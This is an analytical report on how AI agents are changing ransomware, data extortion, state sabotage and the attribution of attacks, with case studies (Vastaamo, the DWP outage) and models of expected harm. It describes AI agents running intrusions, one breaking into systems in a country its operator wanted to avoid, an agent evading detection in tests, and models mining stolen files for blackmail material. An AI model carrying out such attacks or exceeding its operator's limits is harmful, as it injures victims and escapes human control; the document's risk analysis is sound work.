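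NotPetya looked like ransomware, but the attackers had no way to unlock their victims' files. To find the right key, they would have needed the identification code shown on each victim's screen, and researchers at Kaspersky found that this code was random. Security researchers recognised within days that the purpose was destruction, but Britain and the United States didn't publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018, more than seven months after the attack.

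AI could make this disguise work better by making real criminals look more like saboteurs. In 2017, a ransom demand for data that couldn't be recovered was a good sign that the attacker didn't want money. JadePuffer's agent made such a demand in 2026, apparently by accident, after failing to save its key. If unskilled criminals often make that mistake, investigators will learn much less from a missing key. A saboteur could also lease working ransomware from a core group and never hand over the key, though this doesn't require AI.

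A state that disguises its attack as criminal ransomware may still be blamed quickly. In July 2022, hackers attacked the Albanian government with ransomware and disk-wiping software. Albania blamed Iran and cut off diplomatic relations less than two months later.

### Working out who did it

To attribute an attack, or identify who carried it out, investigators compare the attackers' malware, servers, working hours and choice of victims with those in earlier attacks. When spies and criminals use the same attack tool with the same AI model, the code is much less useful for telling them apart.

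The way an attacker got in may not narrow the list of suspects either. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, a deceptive message, a misused account or a remote-access service. Spies and criminals both use all four routes.

An attacker can also plant false clues. The Russian military hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics put traces in their malware that pointed to North Korea, and some researchers initially blamed the wrong country. With a model, an attacker could produce misleading comments in any language with almost no effort. The Russian comment on exploit_agent's server and the Chinese instructions that CrowdStrike found in an ARTEX attack are therefore weaker clues than they once would have been.

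Intelligence agencies can also identify hackers through evidence that doesn't depend on the hackers' tools. According to the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, Dutch intelligence got into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and watched people entering its offices through a security camera. The FBI took only five days to blame North Korea for the Bybit theft, helped by the public record of cryptocurrency payments.

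Agents can also leave new evidence. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 because the group was using its model, and the PaperCut attacker left exposed files that showed how the agents had worked. A careful state could avoid detection by a model's provider by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Shared AI tools will probably confuse large intelligence agencies less than small countries and private companies, which often have only the traces on the victim's machines.

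### When crime looks like an act of war

A government that blames the wrong attacker could retaliate against a country that did nothing. It is hard to infer an attacker's motive from the effects of the attack. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* reports that in October 2026 hackers changed the refrigeration controls at French supermarkets and heated some units above 50°C, so the shops had to throw food away. An extortionist might do this to make a threat believable, while a hostile state might do it to see how the country responds.

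Past cases suggest that governments are fairly careful in how they respond to ransomware attacks. Three days after Colonial shut its pipeline, President Joe Biden said that American intelligence had found no evidence of Russian government involvement, although the criminals appeared to be in Russia. In 2022, the Conti group attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and other public bodies and called for the government's overthrow. President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency and said the country was at war, but no military conflict followed. Costa Rica's restraint is weaker evidence than America's because it has no army.

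Neither attack happened while two armed states were close to fighting. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, American officials might have only hours to decide whether ransomware at a port was an ordinary crime or the start of a Chinese attack. NATO's members agreed in 2021 that several serious cyberattacks might, in some circumstances, together amount to an armed attack. A wave of crimes run by AI agents could therefore look like a single hostile campaign, even if each incident was small.

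Agents also add a danger even when investigators trace an attack to the right country. The PaperCut attacker wanted to avoid China, but the agents broke into a system there anyway. If a government's agent made a similar mistake, investigators could wrongly conclude that the country's leaders had ordered the attack.

### Access held for a crisis

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the United States links to the Chinese government. In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI reported that the group had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The choice of targets didn't fit ordinary spying, and the agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt operational technology (OT) during a crisis or conflict. China denies involvement.

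The group mostly used legitimate accounts and tools already present on the victims' computers, which made it hard to detect. Using agents to maintain such access would be risky, because an agent that keeps trying and failing could expose an operation that people had hidden for years. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra avoided detection only about half the time in Irregular's tests.

Once a government has decided to cause damage, stealth matters much less and speed matters more. If an operator who already had access to a utility needed two days to cause an outage, ten operators would need 20 days to cause outages at 100 utilities. A hundred AI agents working at the same time could, in principle, do it in about two days, even if each worked no faster than a person. Defenders would then have to deal with 100 emergencies at once.

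Volt Typhoon may also have overcome one obstacle to attacking OT that a model can't remove by itself. The American agencies reported that the group had stolen diagrams and documents about industrial equipment, which an agent could use to prepare an attack on a particular site. The other obstacles would remain. Military planners may hesitate to let an agent use access that took five years to build if they can't be sure which systems it will attack.

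### Fear of retaliation

Governments can already carry out destructive attacks without AI. Russian hackers blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and Volt Typhoon's operators have probably been able to disrupt some American utilities for years. They don't appear to have done so, more likely because the United States could respond with its own cyberattacks, sanctions or military force than because they lack the skill.

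If this explanation is right, AI would weaken restraint mainly by making attackers less likely to be identified. Suppose a government expects to gain *G* from an attack, to be identified with probability *q*, and to lose *R* if the victim retaliates. The attack is worthwhile only if *G* is greater than *q* × *R*. If the chance of identification is 90%, the loss from retaliation has to be slightly more than 1.1 times the gain to deter the attack. If the chance is 50%, the loss has to be twice the gain.

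Some governments want to frighten their enemies by letting them know who could attack them, which means giving up some deniability. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged intrusions into US infrastructure in a private meeting and linked them to American support for Taiwan.

The threat of retaliation is weaker against criminals, who have no territory to strike and may live in a country that won't arrest them. It may also be weaker against a heavily sanctioned state, which has less to lose. It is therefore more worrying for criminals and sanctioned states to become more capable than for a large state that already had the skill and chose not to use it to improve by a similar amount.

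### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

A British case from November 2026 shows how little a government may know, or be willing to disclose, in the first days after an attack. The Department for Work and Pensions pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, and spends more than any other British government department. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Welfare and Pension Services Taken Offline Following Cyber Incident* cites a report that the department took down its online services at about 9 p.m. on Thursday, November 26. On Saturday, the department confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to get into its systems.

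People could no longer sign in to their accounts for the state pension, Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit) or Personal Independence Payment (a disability benefit). They also couldn't make new claims online. The department assigned an extra 600 staff to its helplines, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*.

Regular payments continued. The department makes about 2.5 million payments a day, worth some £1.3 billion, so stopping them would have done far more harm than closing the websites. LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack* reports that the platform for Universal Credit, which 8.4 million people receive, returned on Wednesday, December 2. New claimants still had to prove their identity by phone or in person.

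The organisation itself shut down the services as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline did. Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that when nobody knows how far an attacker has moved, "the only safe option is to pull the plug". A hostile state could exploit this caution and might disrupt a department simply by letting defenders find an intruder.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated that the attacker had used AI tools. He then said the government was "confirming" the use of AI, but his office said only that the evidence suggested it, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*. The work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, said his department believed the attacker had used AI.

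Outsiders can't judge the claim from Burnham's explanation, because an ordinary script can also be fast. The government published no timings or commands that might show quick corrections like those JadePuffer's agent made, and Burnham didn't describe what the attack involved. His phrase could mean that an agent ran the intrusion or that a person used a chatbot to write a script, so the case can't be placed on the four-level scale.

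Officials may have had better evidence that they didn't publish. Burnham also had a political reason to emphasise AI, because he used the same appearance to argue that humans must keep control of advanced systems. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that the government's assessment was not a completed forensic finding.

The attacker's identity and motive were also unknown. When LBC asked whether a hostile state was responsible, the skills minister, Jacqui Smith, said she wasn't ruling anything out (*Government minister refuses to rule out state involvement in DWP cyberattack*). The department's account, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, doesn't mention a ransom demand or encrypted files. It says investigators had found no evidence of lost customer data but were still checking whether anyone had accessed or removed information.

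Four days after the attack, the government was willing to say what kind of tools the attacker had used but not who the attacker was. If it had needed to decide by then whether to retaliate, the evidence it had made public would not have justified doing so.

### What official bodies expect

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by independent experts that many governments support, found in February 2026 that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyber operations. It reported no known attack that AI had carried out entirely by itself, and reached no conclusion on whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. The report came out before Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones and before JadePuffer, so it probably understates what agents can now do.

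American intelligence agencies have been clearer about China's intentions. Their 2025 threat assessment described Volt Typhoon as preparation for attacks during a crisis or conflict. The 2024 edition said such attacks would aim to slow American decisions, cause panic and interfere with troop movements. These judgements would be just as important if AI had made no difference to hacking.

*The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), concluded that AI was unlikely to change hostile groups' basic goals but highly likely to make their work faster, larger in scale and more efficient. The agency also expects Russia and China to use AI more routinely by 2028. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, called Chinese activity the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge facing Britain, and described Russian operations as part of a wider effort to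 apply pressure without open war.

The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026. ITPro reports that 337 required the agency's help and 80 were nationally significant. The agency had counted 204 nationally significant attacks the year before. If it classified attacks the same way in both years, the most serious ones became less common while AI models became much more capable.

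The agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, just after that count ended, including some that used what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, a description that fits ARTEX. Some of these attacks compromised systems or took services offline, but the attackers were using known weaknesses. Although the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, the NCSC found that they didn't give attackers abilities beyond those of ordinary hackers.

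The NCSC forecasts that AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80–90%. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency blamed the danger partly on organisations that had bought "tech on the cheap" and left old weaknesses unfixed.

The 80–90% chance is less alarming than it sounds because the forecast also covers attacks that people run and attacks that don't force a hospital to close. If a human crew used AI-powered malware against a water company's billing system, the attack would probably count, even if it didn't interrupt the water supply.

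## What would it mean for personal data?

A government department can't get back a stolen copy of its records the way it can restore a website that it took down as a precaution. Criminals rely on this in data-only extortion, where they steal data and threaten to publish it but don't encrypt anything.

Backups don't protect against data-only extortion, because they restore the victim's access to the data but leave the attacker with a copy. This kind of extortion has grown partly because good backups have become more common. It is also simpler, since the attacker needs no ransomware and avoids the mass encryption that security software looks for.

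A single stolen login can expose the personal data of millions of people. In February 2026, a member of the extortion group ShinyHunters phoned Odido, the largest mobile operator in the Netherlands, and tricked an employee into logging in at a fake website. The group then stole data on more than 6.2 million people, about a third of the country's population, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Dutch Police Arrest ‘Reformed’ Hacker in Shiny Hunters Investigation* (2026).

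An AI agent would also have less to get wrong in a data-only attack, because there is no encryption key to save. JadePuffer's agent ruined its first extortion attempt by failing to save the key.

However, data theft hasn't replaced encryption. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT and security managers at organisations hit by ransomware, found that encryption was becoming more common while payments were falling. The survey may have missed some companies that suffered only data theft, because they might not call it ransomware.

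### What a model can do with stolen files

Criminals often steal far more than they can read, and may threaten to publish gigabytes of files without knowing what is in them. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do the reading. The test used about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

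An ordinary scanning tool found just over 300 passwords in the emails, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were passwords. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of the items it flagged were correct. The scanning tool cost $1.50 to run, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100.

Blackmail material is harder to search for than passwords because it usually has no recognisable form. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each Enron employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. It correctly concluded that one man was having an affair with a colleague, although nobody had told it to look for one. It had to combine clues from many messages, such as errands he discussed with his wife and secret meetings he arranged with the colleague. Processing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars at 2025 prices. The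 Enron emails have been public for more than 20 years, so the model's training data may have included them, which would make the task easier than reading freshly stolen files.

Models also work in languages that a criminal can't read. When Carlini and colleagues translated some of the documents into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the scanning tool found less than a tenth as many passwords as in English, while the model's totals changed by no more than 6%.

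Finding a few sensitive items in a large, mostly harmless collection can still be expensive. The researchers had a model search a million random images from the internet for private financial information. It flagged 210, but only 12 actually contained any. At their estimate of one cent per image, each of those 12 cost about $830 to find. A clinic's database would be a much better target because almost every file in it is sensitive.

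A model could also link records about the same person across several stolen datasets. If a phone company and a clinic both recorded a person's identity number, an ordinary program could match the records. A model would help more with untidy data, such as a name spelled two ways or a letter that mentions someone's job but not their name. The Enron experiment is only indirect evidence of this, because it linked people within a single collection.

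After reading the files, the Ransomware 3.0 prototype wrote a ransom note in every run. Raz and colleagues found that a typical note greeted the victim by name, listed the sensitive files, explained why each one mattered and told the victim what to do next. Personalised extortion was therefore technically possible with open-weight models in 2025. But the researchers had planted the files, some with names that gave away their contents, and no real victim received a note. They expected personalised threats to make more people pay but didn't test this.

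### Vastaamo

Vastaamo was a Finnish company that ran about 25 psychotherapy centres and did some work for the public health system. In November 2018, an intruder copied its patient database, which included names, addresses, identity numbers and therapists' notes on subjects such as affairs and suicide attempts.

The extortion began almost two years later, in autumn 2020, when the attacker demanded 40 bitcoin from the company, then worth about €450,000, and published patients' records to increase the pressure. When the company didn't pay, he emailed the patients, asking each for €200, rising to €500 after 24 hours. The database covered about 33,000 patients, and more than 24,000 people reported receiving demands, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*.

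A court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki, who denies the crimes, and in February 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal increased his sentence to six years and 11 months. Demokraatti's *Korkein oikeus* (2026) reports that on July 13 the Supreme Court refused to hear his case. He had been free during the appeal and was probably abroad, so police issued a wanted notice after the decision.

Very few patients seem to have paid. The convictions covered 20 completed extortions and 20,746 attempted ones, according to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Hovioikeus kovensi Aleksanteri Kivimäen Vastaamo-tuomion kuuteen vuoteen ja 11 kuukauteen*. If those counts reflect who paid, about one in a thousand patients did, for a total of between €4,000 and €10,000. Some people may have paid without telling the police.

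The harm was far out of proportion to that income. Vastaamo went bankrupt within months. Jenni Raiskio, a lawyer for 1,500 of the victims, told a Finnish newspaper that several victims had died by suicide after the leak, according to Silicon UK. Her statement can't show how much the leak contributed to each death. But the appeal court found that the crimes had caused exceptional harm to many especially vulnerable people.

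### What reading and writing would cost

An ordinary script can send the same demand to thousands of people. Reading each patient's notes and writing a separate threat to each one would take much more work without an AI model.

Suppose each of the 33,000 files contained 5,000 words. Someone who read 250 words a minute and then wrote for ten minutes would need half an hour per patient. A model would need about 7,200 tokens for the same job. Raz and colleagues' cost estimate for a full run works out to roughly $30 per million tokens. That is expensive for simple reading, so the table also includes an assumed price of $1 per million for a cheaper model.

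| Who does the work | Amount of work | Total cost | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person paid $20 an hour | 16,500 hours, or about eight working years | $330,000 | $10 |
| A model at $30 per million tokens | 238 million tokens | About $7,100 | $0.22 |
| A model at $1 per million tokens | 238 million tokens | About $240 | Less than $0.01 |

If one patient in a thousand paid €200, the expected income would be €0.20 per patient. A criminal who hired people to write the threats would need one patient in 20 to pay just to cover the writers' wages. At Vastaamo's payment rate, the expensive model would roughly break even and the cheaper one would make a profit. These figures treat euros and dollars as equal and leave out the costs of the break-in, money laundering and answering frightened patients who have never bought bitcoin.

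A criminal might prefer to contact only some of the victims. Vastaamo's patients included politicians and police officers, and a model could pick out the few hundred people with the most to lose. A person could then handle those cases and demand far more than €200. Model refusals would only partly prevent this, because the smaller model in Ransomware 3.0 usually complied when told to read sensitive files.

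### Threats to staff and their families

Criminals can also pressure a company by frightening its staff. The 2026 edition of Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* found that 37% of attacks involved threats against the friends or family of staff. Attackers "doxed" a quarter of targets or their families by publishing private details such as home addresses, and 23% reported "swatting", in which someone makes a false emergency call to send armed police to a person's home. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) adds that at 14% of the organisations, employees or relatives had to change jobs, offices or homes.

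These figures come from a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries by Semperis, a security vendor. Some are percentages of attacks and others of respondents or victims, so they aren't directly comparable. Some also look high. Semperis found that 59% of respondents had paid a ransom, about twice Chainalysis's estimate of the payment rate. Part of the gap may be because Semperis counted anyone who had paid at least once, and most respondents had been attacked several times. The 19% of victims who reported a physical intrusion are harder to explain, because ransomware crews usually work remotely.

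The survey is reasonable evidence that criminals threaten staff fairly often, but its exact rates are doubtful and it can't show whether the problem is growing. Semperis (2025) used a different measure and reported threats of physical harm to executives in 40% of attacks.

The published figures also do not link these threats to AI, although a model could make them easier to carry out. Personnel files often contain home addresses and emergency contacts, and a model could quickly match these details to the managers who decide whether to pay.

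### Harm that outlasts the attack

Nobody can replace a stolen diagnosis, fingerprint or school report on a child's behaviour the way a bank can replace a stolen card number within days. After the Vastaamo leak, Finland sped up a law allowing people to change their personal identity codes following a serious breach. A new code makes identity theft harder, but it can't make published therapy notes private again.

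Vastaamo's patients were still dealing with the theft in 2026. In June, Finland's Insurance Court increased the compensation for suffering paid to 11 of them, according to Kaleva's *Vakuutusoikeus korotti yli kymmenen Vastaamo-uhrin kärsimyskorvauksia* (2026). Victims can join a settlement process until 2029, more than a decade after the break-in.

Data stolen years ago could become more dangerous. A criminal who kept a database that was too large to read in 2020 can now use a model to analyse it, and the organisation that lost it can't prevent this.

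People also have little control over who holds such data. They can avoid a social network, but they can hardly live without the hospitals, phone companies and electricity suppliers that need their personal details. Many of the people affected by the Change Healthcare breach had probably never heard of the company. Agents have already helped steal data on a large scale, as in the South Korean thefts.

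### Does paying keep the data private?

A company can test a decryption key it buys, but if it pays criminals not to release stolen personal data, it can't check that they will honor the promise, because they can easily keep another copy.

In a 2025 Semperis survey, 3% of victims who paid received working keys but later found that the attackers had published or otherwise misused their data. The true share is probably higher, since victims may never learn that attackers sold their data privately.

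Paying a ransom may not stop criminals from keeping or reusing stolen data. When Britain's National Crime Agency took over LockBit's systems in February 2024, it found data from victims who had paid. PowerSchool, which provides software to North American schools, paid a ransom after a theft in December 2024. In May 2025, it confirmed that someone was using the same data to extort individual school districts. Change Healthcare also faced a second demand after paying.

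Nobody knows how often paying keeps stolen data private, because victims whose data stays private have no reason to publicise it. An established gang has some reason to keep its word, since future victims won't pay if past ones were cheated. That incentive is weaker for the many short-lived ransomware brands and for a lone criminal running an AI agent without a brand. An affiliate may also keep a copy that the core group can't delete.

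### What the law gives the people affected

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must normally tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about a breach. It must also tell the people affected "without undue delay" if the risk to them is high, and explain the likely consequences. The United States has no general federal equivalent. Each state has its own law, and health care organisations covered by federal privacy rules have at most 60 days to tell patients.

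A breach notice lets people change passwords, watch for fraud and recognise extortion emails, but it doesn't delete the criminals' copy of the data. A court order has similar limits. New Zealand's High Court granted an interim injunction after intruders took medical documents on more than 120,000 people from the patient portal ManageMyHealth in late 2025, but an anonymous criminal abroad can ignore an injunction.

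The deadlines also start only when the organisation learns of the breach. Vastaamo's patients found out almost two years after the theft. A criminal using a model could write to thousands of people within hours of stealing their files, before the company had warned them, even if it met every deadline.

The law may not require the protection that would have made Vastaamo's patient files useless to a thief. Finland's data protection authority fined the company €608,000, but it was already bankrupt. A district court convicted its former chief executive, Ville Tapio, because the company hadn't encrypted the patient data or replaced names with codes. The appeal court acquitted him in December 2025, holding that neither the GDPR nor Finnish health law required those measures, according to MTV Uutiset's *Hovioikeus antaa tänään tuomionsa Aleksanteri Kivimäen Vastaamo-syytteistä*. If other courts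 interpret the law the same way, executives will have less personal reason to pay for such protection, and thieves will be able to use AI models to read more of the files they steal.

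## How much more harm should be expected?

A model that can read more of what it steals raises the damage from each theft. Total harm also depends on how many criminals there are, how often they attack and how often they succeed. Multiplying the four factors gives the expected harm in a year:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same formula but combines the first two factors into one figure for the volume of attacks. It defines the harm that AI adds as the total harm with AI minus the total without it. Because the factors multiply, harm would roughly double if AI raised each one by 20%.

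| Factor | Does AI raise it? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Probably | The FBI believes ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks |
| Attempts per attacker | Yes | One attacker's agents got into PaperCut systems at 395 organisations, mostly within two days |
| Chance of success | Unclear | Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine, but nobody knows how it would have done without AI |
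| Damage per success | Sometimes | JadePuffer's agent left data that nobody could restore, and models can search stolen files for blackmail material |

The evidence is strongest for attempts. Nobody has measured how much any of the four factors has changed across all attackers, so any estimate of the total increase in harm has to rely partly on expert judgement.

### From benchmark scores to expected losses

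Murray and colleagues, whose estimates for a human crew appear above, tried to estimate every term in the formula. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a research workshop, counts their approach among the field's few foundations. They modelled nine kinds of attack, including ransomware against small and large companies and sabotage of small and large electricity suppliers, and measured all harm in dollars.

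For each attack, they first estimated the four factors for an attacker without AI. As with the human crew, they calculated the chance of success by multiplying the chances for separate ATT&CK tactics, each estimated on the assumption that the attacker had completed the previous one.

To work out what a benchmark score means for a real attack, they then used two benchmarks, Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies had paid people to find. They ranked the tasks in each by difficulty. They then asked experts to suppose that an AI could solve every task up to a given one, and to estimate how likely a criminal using it would be to get into a network and how many criminals would attempt the attack.

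Models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. OpenAI's o3 had found five of the BountyBench flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, counting from the easiest. Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113, then counted how many tasks they could include, starting from the easiest, before the sum of the ranks exceeded 113. The result was 14, so they treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. This is a crude way to describe a model that failed most of the easy tasks and solved some hard ones.

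Nine cybersecurity experts answered the questions for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Each gave a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence, discussed the answers with the others, and answered again. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, and another gave the same figure for every task, however hard.

Each scenario required about 50 estimates from each person, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other eight scenarios, asking it to answer as five invented experts. They checked this method on the small-company scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times as large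 with the human experts' estimates as with the model's.

### What the estimates show

Expected harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further with a hypothetical AI that could solve every benchmark task.

In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of criminals attacking small companies and the number of successful attacks on them. It had much less effect on large companies, where expected harm fell slightly at the 2025 level of ability. Claude's explanation was that AI tools would mislead skilled criminals and slow them down. The fall may also be an artefact, because Claude gave narrower ranges than the researchers used for the estimates without AI. Narrower ranges leave out rare, very large losses and so lower the average.

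In the sabotage scenarios, state hackers get from a power company's office network into its operational technology (OT) and cut off electricity. An attack on the smaller supplier would leave tens of thousands of customers without power, and an attack on the larger one would leave about a million without it. Claude judged that the AI of 2025 couldn't help much with the sophisticated exploits needed against the larger supplier, but that an AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks probably could. The number of groups attempting attacks rose more for the larger supplier, while successful attacks rose more for the smaller one.

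These results are better for comparing scenarios than for predicting losses. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could use an AI's full ability without any safeguards, and they didn't model defenders improving in response. Both choices raise the estimates, while relying on Claude for eight scenarios probably lowers them. The ranges also widened as the AI became more capable, so the estimates are least certain for the strongest models, which matter most now.

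The finding that the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of a change in harm already looks doubtful. It was partly based on Claude's prediction that attackers would run short of servers and fear the police, but the PaperCut attacker reached hundreds of organisations in two days. Charles Carmakal of Google's security company Mandiant said that a team of a few people can now attack hundreds of organisations, according to Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*.

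### A worked example

Actual incidents offer a check on expert guesses. Adevărul reports that Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 extortion incidents in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of active groups rose from 33 to 114. Most of the growth came from this increase in groups, since the average number of incidents per group rose by only about a third, from about 45 a year to 62.

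Orange counted about 7,500 incidents in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace the year would end with about 10,000, or 41% more than in 2025.

An incident is an attack that reached the extortion stage, so the number of incidents depends on both the number of attempts and the success rate. To separate the two, the table uses the 6.4% success rate that Murray and colleagues estimated for a human crew. The real rate is unknown, but the comparisons between rows don't depend on it.

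| | Attempts | Success rate | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 111,000 | 6.4% | 7,100 |
| Attempts double, success rate halves | 222,000 | 3.2% | 7,100 |
| Attempts double, success rate falls by 30% | 222,000 | 4.5% | 10,000 |
| 41% more groups, no change in how they work | 156,000 | 6.4% | 10,000 |

If agents doubled their attempts but succeeded half as often, the number of incidents would stay the same. But failed attacks would rise from about 104,000 to 215,000, and defenders would have to investigate many of them.

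The last two rows both total 10,000 incidents, one with clumsy agents and the other without AI. The total therefore can't show whether AI caused the rise.

### Why the rise can't simply be credited to AI

Extortion grew just as fast before agents were common. Orange recorded increases of 46% in 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Manufacturing Top Targeted Industry in Record-Breaking Cyber Extortion* (2023), and 44.5% in 2025, according to Univers Freebox's *Don’t Go to the Police*. A 41% rise in 2026 would be slightly smaller than either.

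There are other explanations too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) reports that Nord Security found 50% more attacks from July to September 2026 than a year earlier. Nord thought police action had made the 2025 figure unusually low. It also pointed to the spread of theft without encryption, which takes less work, and to a feud between the two largest groups, The Gentlemen and Qilin. The founder of The Gentlemen had apparently fallen out with Qilin over money and was luring its affiliates away by offering them 90% of each ransom.

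The size of the rise is uncertain as well. Comparitech, which compares technology services, found a 61% increase for the same three months. Clubic's *Ransomware : la France entre dans le top 6 mondial* reports that the security vendor Bitdefender found an increase of only 5.9% for the first half of the year. Attacks may have accelerated over the summer, but the companies also count them differently.

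Many of these counts rely on criminals' own claims. Victims had confirmed only 247, or 9%, of the 2,627 attacks in Comparitech's count, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). Some of the rest may be invented or old. In July, for example, a group called DeadLock published a batch of victims apparently from earlier attacks. The counts can also miss attacks, since criminals have less reason to name a victim who pays quickly.

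Official figures can show a different trend. France's cybersecurity agency recorded 128 ransomware attacks in 2025, down from 141 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *France*. The agency also checked 460 possible data leaks and could link only 42% to a real break-in. Its numbers cover only the attacks in France that it hears about, but they are a good reason not to treat the worldwide counts as precise.

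It is therefore reasonable to expect tens of per cent more extortion in 2026 than in 2025, but not to attribute a particular share of the increase to AI.

### What could slow the growth

Victims are becoming less willing to pay. The ransomware response firm Coveware found that 19% of its clients' cases ended in payment in the second quarter of 2026, a record low. The figure was 15% for cases where criminals had only stolen data (ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026)). The rates rose slightly in the third quarter, but nearly 80% of cases still ended without payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

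Suppose that 28% of 7,100 victims paid in 2025, using Chainalysis's rate, and that 20% of 10,000 pay in 2026. The number of payers would stay at about 2,000. The two rates come from different groups of victims, so this is only an illustration of how attacks could rise 41% without more victims paying. Victims would still be worse off overall, because the number who refused to pay would rise from about 5,100 to 8,000, and they would still have to rebuild their systems or deal with a leak.

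Falling payments have already made it less profitable to steal data from many organisations through a single zero-day exploit, a strategy that AI might otherwise make more attractive. In 2021, Cl0p bought a zero-day exploit for a file-transfer product and stole data from more than 100 organisations. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of them paid, probably earning the group tens of millions of dollars. Cl0p repeated the method four times, most recently against users of Oracle's business software in late 2025, but Coveware thinks the method is becoming less effective. If AI made zero-days cheaper, these campaigns would cost less to run, but victims would be no more likely to pay.

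Criminals may respond by changing tactics. Coveware expects some groups to return to simpler ways of disrupting victims, which bring in more predictable income than stolen data. If that means more encryption, each attack would do more harm to hospitals and utilities, even if the number of attacks stopped growing. Other groups demand money from a victim's customers. After the South African technology company MIP Holdings paid The Gentlemen to delete its data, the group began listing MIP's clients on its leak site to extort them too.

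Criminals also compete for the same weak networks. Suppose 10,000 organisations have a particular flaw and attackers choose among them at random. Because some organisations would be hit more than once, 5,000 break-ins would reach about 3,900 of them, and 10,000 break-ins would reach about 6,300, only 61% more. Competition is increasing. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that 117 ransomware brands claimed victims in the third quarter of 2026, up from 91 in the second. But the supply of targets can also grow if AI finds more flaws or makes smaller organisations worth attacking.

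More attempts also give attackers more chances of getting caught, especially when their agents are easy to detect. France's agency partly credited police operations for its falling numbers. In 2026, Spanish and German police dismantled the KillSec group and arrested three people, including a suspected operator aged 16. However, arrests haven't reduced the number of groups, since 42 brands claimed their first known victims in the third quarter.

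Criminals' own time may be another limit on harm. Guy Segal, chief executive of the Israeli response firm Sygnia, told Reuters that when an American company tried to send a ransomware gang the payment it had agreed to, the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently" (*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, Claims Journal, 2026, republished from a late November Reuters report).

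This is only one executive's anecdote, but it fits the idea that agents have sped up the break-ins more than the negotiations that follow. A gang could also use a model for some of the negotiating. Laundering is probably a weaker limit, because criminals can hire someone to do it for a small percentage, although a surge in demand could raise the price. Neither bottleneck protects victims, whose files stay locked while the gang deals with others.

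### When the responders are full

Reuters surveyed 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, which Orange's nine-month count doesn't include. Most reported large increases in breaches, many of 30% to 100% compared with the previous October or the rest of 2026.

| Firm | October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled from a year earlier |
| Cisco | Incidents more than double the 2026 average |
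| Kroll | Up 72% from a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% from a year earlier, but no rise in severe incidents |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% from a year earlier |
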